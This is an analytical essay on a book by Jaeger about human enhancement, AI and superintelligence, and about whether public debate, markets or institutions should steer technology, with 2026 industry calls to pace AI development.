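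### Pills, implants and virtual worlds

Jaeger also describes ways of changing humans without altering their genes. Millions of people already take stimulants such as modafinil and Ritalin in the hope of thinking better, though he concedes that the results are disputed. He expects brain implants to improve mood, memory and intelligence, and illustrates this with a trilogy by the novelist Andreas Eschbach in which people with implanted chips merge into a single mind. Jaeger says the technical foundations are becoming real because brain-computer interfaces can transfer "contents" from a brain to a machine. These interfaces record electrical signals, and software learns which patterns go with, say, the intention to move a hand, so his description makes them sound more like telepathy than they are.

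Jaeger describes a virtual reality horror film that puts the viewer in a wheelchair in an asylum and causes real sweating and a racing heart. He concludes from this that people's perception and their "self-model", their picture of themselves, can be altered almost at will. But the viewer can take the headset off, and a pill wears off, while removing an implant takes surgery and an embryo's edited genes stay for life. By calling all of these "changing humans", Jaeger obscures how much they differ in reversibility, which is the difference that matters most when people decide what to allow.

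### What the preface scenario requires

All these technologies meet in the preface, which is set in the middle of the 22nd century. Jaeger gets there by way of Michio Kaku's predictions for 2100, which also include far greater mental powers. From such a world, he argues, it would not be far to the end of humanity as we know it. His scenario has four elements, which need very different things:

| Element | What it would require |
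|---|---|
| A network intelligence that rules the earth | A superintelligence with control of the internet and data flows |
| Genetically and neurologically enhanced humans who live forever | Safe editing of many genes at once, brain enhancement and an end to ageing |
| Cyborgs who live forever | Brains connected directly to quantum computers and AI, and an end to ageing and disease |
| Unenhanced people without rights | A political order that denies them rights |

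Nobody has built any of the first three. The fourth, which causes the harm, requires no new technology. Jaeger assumes that people with lesser abilities would lose their rights, but rights today don't depend on ability. A professor has no more votes than somebody with a severe learning disability. The scenario depends on this changing, and Jaeger doesn't explain why it would.

Calling the three groups separate species is also doubtful. Implants are not hereditary, so cyborgs would have ordinary babies, and enhanced humans would remain a separate group only if they had no children with anyone else.

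The missing reason could be inequality. Visscher and colleagues show that the benefits might be spread very unevenly. If 1% of people had edits that lowered their LDL cholesterol by five standard deviations, the population average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. The geneticist Gerald Schwank, whom Ganz interviewed, considers unnecessary enhancement dangerous because humans are competitive. Once some parents buy an advantage, others may feel they have to follow, and those who can't afford it fall behind, which could produce a ruling class even if no machine is involved.

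The network intelligence is a separate danger. If it really ruled the earth, the enhanced humans and cyborgs would keep their privileges only as long as it let them. Jaeger combines two catastrophes in one scenario, and preventing one would do little to prevent the other.

His essay makes a similar mistake with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* by calling its castes genetic. Huxley published the novel in 1932, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. In the novel, the state stunts embryos with alcohol and too little oxygen, then trains the children to accept their rank. The castes come from a government with total power over reproduction, which is a different problem from parents having too much choice.

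### Genetic engineering and AI compared

In the same essay, Jaeger treats CRISPR and AI as parts of one emergency and warns that only a small window of time remains before technologies and social norms become hard to change. The window for germline editing is larger than he suggests. If clinics produced 10,000 edited babies a year for 25 years, those people would make up about 0.003% of humanity. Governments could observe the first of them as adults before many more were born. Governments have much less time with AI, because a developer can release a system to millions of people within a day. The developer can also quickly withdraw it from its own servers, but not from computers where people have downloaded a copy.

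Access to gene editing also differs from access to AI. CRISPR itself is cheap, but producing an edited baby requires a fertility clinic, skilled embryologists and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy. The most powerful AI models are extremely expensive to train but cheap to use. Biological weapons are the exception among genetic technologies, since a pathogen needs no clinic and copies itself. Jaeger mentions that in 2016 the US director of national intelligence listed gene editing among possible threats from weapons of mass destruction, and adds that the public can hardly control military research.

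It is easier to see who could stop germline editing than who could stop AI. States can ban germline editing and inspect clinics, although couples can travel abroad and laws can have loopholes. The lawyer Jochen Taupitz, quoted by BioSkop, says that Germany's Embryo Protection Act forbids artificial changes to the human germline but has considerable gaps. With AI, governments could start with the few companies able to train the strongest models, but each company and country has reason to fear that its rivals will continue. If Jaeger is right about superintelligence, AI may reach a point after which nobody can stop it.

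A ban on germline editing, however, can only prevent new edits. A government can shut down an AI system, but it can't forbid people with edited genes to have children without taking away a basic right, and Jaeger wrote the preface to warn against a world in which some humans have fewer rights than others.

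## Who should steer technology, and what reviewers made of the book

The third part of the book is about who should steer technology. Jaeger concludes that an informed public should, after ruling out the alternatives. He makes the argument most briefly in the ruprecht interview. People shouldn't do everything that is technically possible, he says, and markets won't hold them back, because companies consider whether a technology works and what it will earn, not whether society can accept it. He also considers politicians unprepared and says a small elite in Silicon Valley has no mandate to decide for everyone else.

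This kind of argument works only if the list of candidates is complete and the one left after ruling out the others can do the job. Jaeger's list leaves out courts and expert authorities, which already make many decisions about technology.

### Dürrenmatt's physicists

Jaeger takes his starting question from *Die Physiker* (The Physicists), Friedrich Dürrenmatt's 1961 play. Its hero, Möbius, pretends to be mad and hides in an asylum so that nobody can misuse his discoveries. He burns his papers, but the head doctor has already copied them and built a business empire on them. Jaeger told ruprecht that Dürrenmatt gave a somewhat fatalistic answer, that people will do whatever is technically possible anyway.

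Dürrenmatt completed his answer in his notes to the play, where he wrote that the content of physics concerns physicists but its effects concern everyone, and that what concerns everyone can only be solved by everyone. Jaeger reaches the same conclusion more than half a century later. The plot also fits his argument, because the discoveries end up with a private owner nobody chose. But it illustrates his biggest difficulty, because a public that decides against a technology can't take back the ideas behind it, just as Möbius can't take back what he has thought.

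### The case against the market

Jaeger spent most of his career in finance, so his criticism of markets doesn't come from an outsider. He sets it out in *Fantasies of technological omnipotence*, an essay that shares the phrase "Silicon Valley Dream" with a heading in chapter 10. He names five forces that keep markets from producing socially acceptable results:

- Investors and inventors are biased by their interests and ideologies.
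- Hardly anyone outside a field can assess what AI or CRISPR will do, which makes manipulation easy.
- Investors keep the profits while society bears the risks (economists call such costs externalities).
- Companies lobby against rules.
- Digital markets tend to have a single winner, whose monopoly is hard to break.

The point about externalities is the strongest, and Jaeger later found a good example. In *The myth of the "invisible hand"* (2020), he describes a factory of the Swiss company Lonza that emitted nitrous oxide equivalent to about 600,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year. A catalyst costing 12 million francs would have stopped the emissions, but Lonza wanted the state to pay for it and tried to earn 95 francs in climate credits for every tonne avoided. Jaeger puts the damage from a tonne of CO₂ at roughly $450, or $270 million a year for this factory. That estimate is high, but even a tenth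 of it would make one year's damage more than twice the price of the catalyst. Lonza had little reason to install it because other people bore the damage.

This shows that the state should tax or forbid some things, as most economists would accept, but not that markets are the wrong way to develop technology. Jaeger opens his essay on Silicon Valley with Genentech, whose genetically engineered insulin came onto the market in 1982. Its founders got rich, and diabetics got a better supply of insulin. Jaeger concedes in *The dilemma of modern science* that the combination of science and business produced much of the West's prosperity and health, but he complains that the market's "invisible hand", if it exists at all, is blind to human values.

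Jaeger's examples of successful limits are drug approval, nuclear safety rules and the American judgments against tobacco companies, all of which came from legislators, authorities and courts. This fits badly with his low opinion of politicians and suggests that he gave up on existing institutions too early.

### Politicians and billionaires

Jaeger cites Angela Merkel as evidence against politicians. He told ruprecht that although she was a physicist, she wanted to understand only after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 that nuclear power becomes dangerous as soon as the cooling fails. This is an odd example for someone who wants better-informed decisions, because Merkel surely knew what happens to a reactor without cooling. Fukushima changed how likely she thought such an accident was in a rich, technically advanced country, and how voters felt about it. If a physics degree didn't prepare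 her, reading a few science blogs seems unlikely to prepare everyone else.

Jaeger relies on the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil to show the power of Silicon Valley. He exaggerates Kurzweil's position by calling him Google's chief technology strategist, when Google had hired him as a director of engineering. His account of Thiel is better supported. Thiel had backed Donald Trump's campaign and, Jaeger wrote, had great influence in the president's team. Worry about Silicon Valley's power has since become common. Stanford University's *New book takes on the dominance of Silicon Valley billionaires* presents a book by the humanities professor Adrian Daub, who writes that companies have stopped promising people the world and "are instead content to dominate it".

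### Intellectual honesty and the Bayesian mind

In chapter 9, Jaeger sets two preconditions for letting the public decide. The first is intellectual honesty, which means refusing to deceive oneself about what one knows. He took the term from Metzinger, who wrote the essay *Spirituality and Intellectual Honesty* (2013). In *The dilemma of modern science*, Jaeger adds that people must face the likely consequences of their beliefs without telling themselves that everything will be all right. Where experts disagree, nobody should trust their own opinion very much.

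This needn't lead to indecision. *Open mindedness and the phenomenology of (un)certainty* distinguishes open-mindedness from hedging, since a person can defend a claim and still accept that it might be false.

Jaeger calls this attitude spiritual, though he told ruprecht that he meant only honesty, openness and wanting to know, nothing religious. He nevertheless wanted religious communities to take part in the debate. In *Science and Spirituality*, he wrote that a purely scientific discussion can hardly deal with problems such as climate change and nuclear threats. Including religious communities conflicts somewhat with Metzinger's view that dogmatic religion is the opposite of intellectual honesty. If honesty in Metzinger's sense were a precondition for the debate, many believers would be excluded.

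The second precondition is what Jaeger calls the Bayesian mind, after the 18th-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. A Bayesian holds beliefs to a certain degree and adjusts them according to how well new evidence fits each possibility. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 70% chance that a new AI system is safe. The company that built it announces that it is. If the company would have announced this anyway, the citizen has learned nothing and should stay at 70%. Then outside testers examine the system with a test that 95% of safe systems pass, but also 40% of dangerous ones. The system passes:

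chance that it is safe = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40) ≈ 0.85.

If it had failed, the chance would have dropped to about 16%. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise the chance from 85% to 93%, but a second test that makes the same errors as the first would barely raise it.

Jaeger applied his own standard of independence in a dispute over air pollution. In January 2019 the lung specialist Dieter Köhler and the engineer Thomas Koch claimed that there was no solid evidence that particulate matter and nitrogen oxides in the air harm people's health. They also said that all the information came from essentially the same source. That would be a good objection if it were true, because a thousand studies with a shared error are worth little more than one. Jaeger replied in *Protect science!* that countless independent studies had contributed to the consensus. He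 also rebutted their argument that smokers, who inhale far more of these pollutants, would have to die within months if the studies were right. He pointed out that smokers don't smoke around the clock, whereas everyone, including babies, breathes polluted air.

His arguments are good, but his tone sets a poor example of intellectual honesty. He calls the claim about a single source "a plain lie" without showing that Köhler and Koch knew it was false. If even he found his own preconditions hard to meet in a heated debate, it is a lot to expect a whole society to meet them.

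Bayesian reasoning also can't settle everything. A citizen who started at 10% would reach only 21% after the first test, and would still disagree with the one who had reached 85%. Even two people who agree on 85% may disagree about whether a 15% chance of danger is acceptable. Jaeger writes in *The dilemma of modern science* that scientific findings leave values out, so the public conversation has to address them.

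### Big Talk and the manifesto

Jaeger calls this conversation "Big Talk", as opposed to small talk. The headings of chapter 11 include "The round table" and "Everyone has something to say", but also "Egoism, a discontinued model" and one about a technological land of plenty. For German readers, the round table recalls the winter of 1989–90, when East Germany's opposition and government met and agreed on free elections. Those talks could achieve something because the government had already lost control of the streets, but no comparable pressure forces Google to negotiate.

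The book closes with a 16-page manifesto under four headings:

1. A right and a duty for all to have a say
2. Shared values and sources of meaning
3. Clarity in thought and action
4. New economic structures and social systems

The duty in the first heading is more unusual than the right. The nearest existing model is jury service, where the state picks people by lot and they have to turn up. Such a duty would have an advantage over voluntary debate, which attracts people with time and strong opinions. The fourth heading is by far the most ambitious but gets only about four pages.

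When ruprecht asked what the conversation could look like in practice, Jaeger made more modest suggestions. He recommended science blogs such as SciLogs, where he was an author. He wanted journalists to take scientific congresses as seriously as the World Economic Forum in Davos, and said he would like to attend a Google conference as a reporter to find out how far the company had got with its quantum computer. He also wanted teachers to bring current questions into the classroom. Above all, he was counting on people then aged 20 to 30 (now roughly 29 to 39), whom he considered more global than any generation before them.

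These are sensible suggestions, but every one of them is about spreading information. None produces a decision.

### Can public debate steer technology?

If breakthroughs really arrive every month, no society can debate each one, but general rules can make that unnecessary. Legislators decided what drug manufacturers must prove, for example, and an authority now applies that rule to each new drug without a public debate. Metzinger's *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* proposes something similar for AI, a minimal set of ethical and legal constraints that political institutions should adopt and continuously revise. A society can also debate a technology long before it has to make a decision. The German parliament voted to phase out nuclear power less than four months after Fukushima, but Germans had been arguing about it for decades.

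The same case shows the weakness of this approach, since the argument became law only after a disaster. Strict drug approval in Germany also owes much to the thalidomide scandal. If Jaeger is right about superintelligence, there may be no chance to learn from the first disaster it causes.

Jaeger answers doubts about laypeople by saying that they need the big picture, not the details. This is convincing when the question is what kind of future people want, but less so when the answer depends on a detail. For example, almost everyone agrees that companies shouldn't release a dangerous AI system, but they disagree about whether the companies' tests would reveal the danger. Citizens can't work that out from the big picture, but they can decide who should do the testing and who should pay for it.

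They also need somewhere to get the large picture. Jaeger told ruprecht that the internet offers incredible possibilities for becoming informed. In *Key technology Artificial Intelligence*, he later repeated a former Google employee's claim that YouTube uses simulations of almost two billion people to keep them watching as long as possible. If that is even roughly right, Big Talk would take place on platforms whose owners profit from distraction, and Jaeger doesn't explain how it would survive there.

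Citizens' assemblies avoid part of this problem by bringing randomly chosen people together with experts. In 2023 the British campaign group Connected by Data took 11 members of the public to events held around the government's AI Safety Summit, and within days they had agreed on recommendations. In early 2024 Belgium invited 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI over three weekends. These panels are decent evidence that ordinary people can follow the subject and reach agreement, but even if they do, it may matter little. The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024, before the Belgian panel had finished.

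Citizens' assemblies have more influence when someone has to respond to them. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended loosening the country's ban on abortion. The government called a referendum, and voters approved the change a year later. Jaeger lived in Switzerland, where citizens can force a national vote. His 2020 essay on the invisible hand ends with one such vote, on making Swiss companies liable for violations abroad. Just over half of the voters supported the proposal, but it failed because most cantons rejected it, so the result depended on how the votes were counted.

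Discussion that isn't tied to a decision can suit the companies well. Metzinger learned this as a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI. Jaeger had used the group's work in the title of a blog post as his example of how to shape technological progress. In his slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) complained that industry dominated the group's guidelines and that they had no non-negotiable red lines left. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on some of the drafts, quotes his conclusion that "industry organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". This criticism is a serious problem for Jaeger because it comes from the philosopher he trusted most and concerns just the kind of discussion he was calling for.

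Even a country that reaches a decision may find it has no effect, which is more of a problem for AI than for germline editing. If Germany decided not to build powerful AI, its citizens would still live with the systems other countries built. Jaeger predicted in *Key technology Artificial Intelligence* that the country with the most advanced AI would probably become the dominant economic and military power. He wrote that the United States and China were competing for this position and that Europeans had become bystanders. He also rejected giving up technological development, because new technologies have solved so many problems. His answer to ruprecht was a "world public" that values democratic discussion. But a world public can't pass laws, and it has no reliable way of hearing people in countries without a free press.

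### When the companies ask for limits

In 2026 the pressure to slow AI development has come partly from inside the industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. He would also require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

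Jaeger expected companies to lobby against rules, so this might have surprised him. According to the December 2026 Axios report *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks is a Silicon Valley investor, but his objection reflects the same distrust of Silicon Valley as Jaeger's. It should be taken seriously, because large companies can afford inspections that might ruin a small competitor. But the waiting period would mostly hold back the leading companies, including Amodei's own, and a rule can be good even if the person proposing it gains from it. The employees are harder to accuse of self-interest, because a slower industry could cost them money.

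Jaeger would have been bothered more by who is having this argument. It is mainly between the heads of AI companies, their staff and the president's advisers, and the measures Amodei proposes give new powers to testers and governments rather than to citizens. A citizens' panel like the Belgian one, which needed about two months for its three weekends, could meet during a 60- to 90-day wait if the organisers had recruited its members beforehand and the government had to answer them.

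### What reviewers made of the book

The book has received little press coverage. The best-known comment comes from VDI nachrichten, the weekly newspaper of the Association of German Engineers, and is quoted in publicity material for the book. The reviewer praises Jaeger for explaining complex processes without moralizing, and adds that the book is not light reading. The quotation is cut off there, and publicists choose such lines to sell books. It covers only the style, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer agreed with Jaeger about superintelligence or Big Talk. The same material describes his books as widely noticed, which is also a promotional claim.

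*Das Dilemma der modernen Wissenschaften*, on the website theology.de, is the German version of Jaeger's own essay *The dilemma of modern science*, not a theologian's response.

The ruprecht interview isn't a review either, but the interviewer, Tillmann Heise, called Jaeger's diagnosis of the present radical and asked how he had arrived at it. He also asked whether understanding the opportunities and dangers of science would be enough to keep people in charge of their future, or whether that future already belonged to those developing the key technologies. Jaeger answered that people can shape their future and urgently need a public debate, but he didn't say how the debate would bind the developers.
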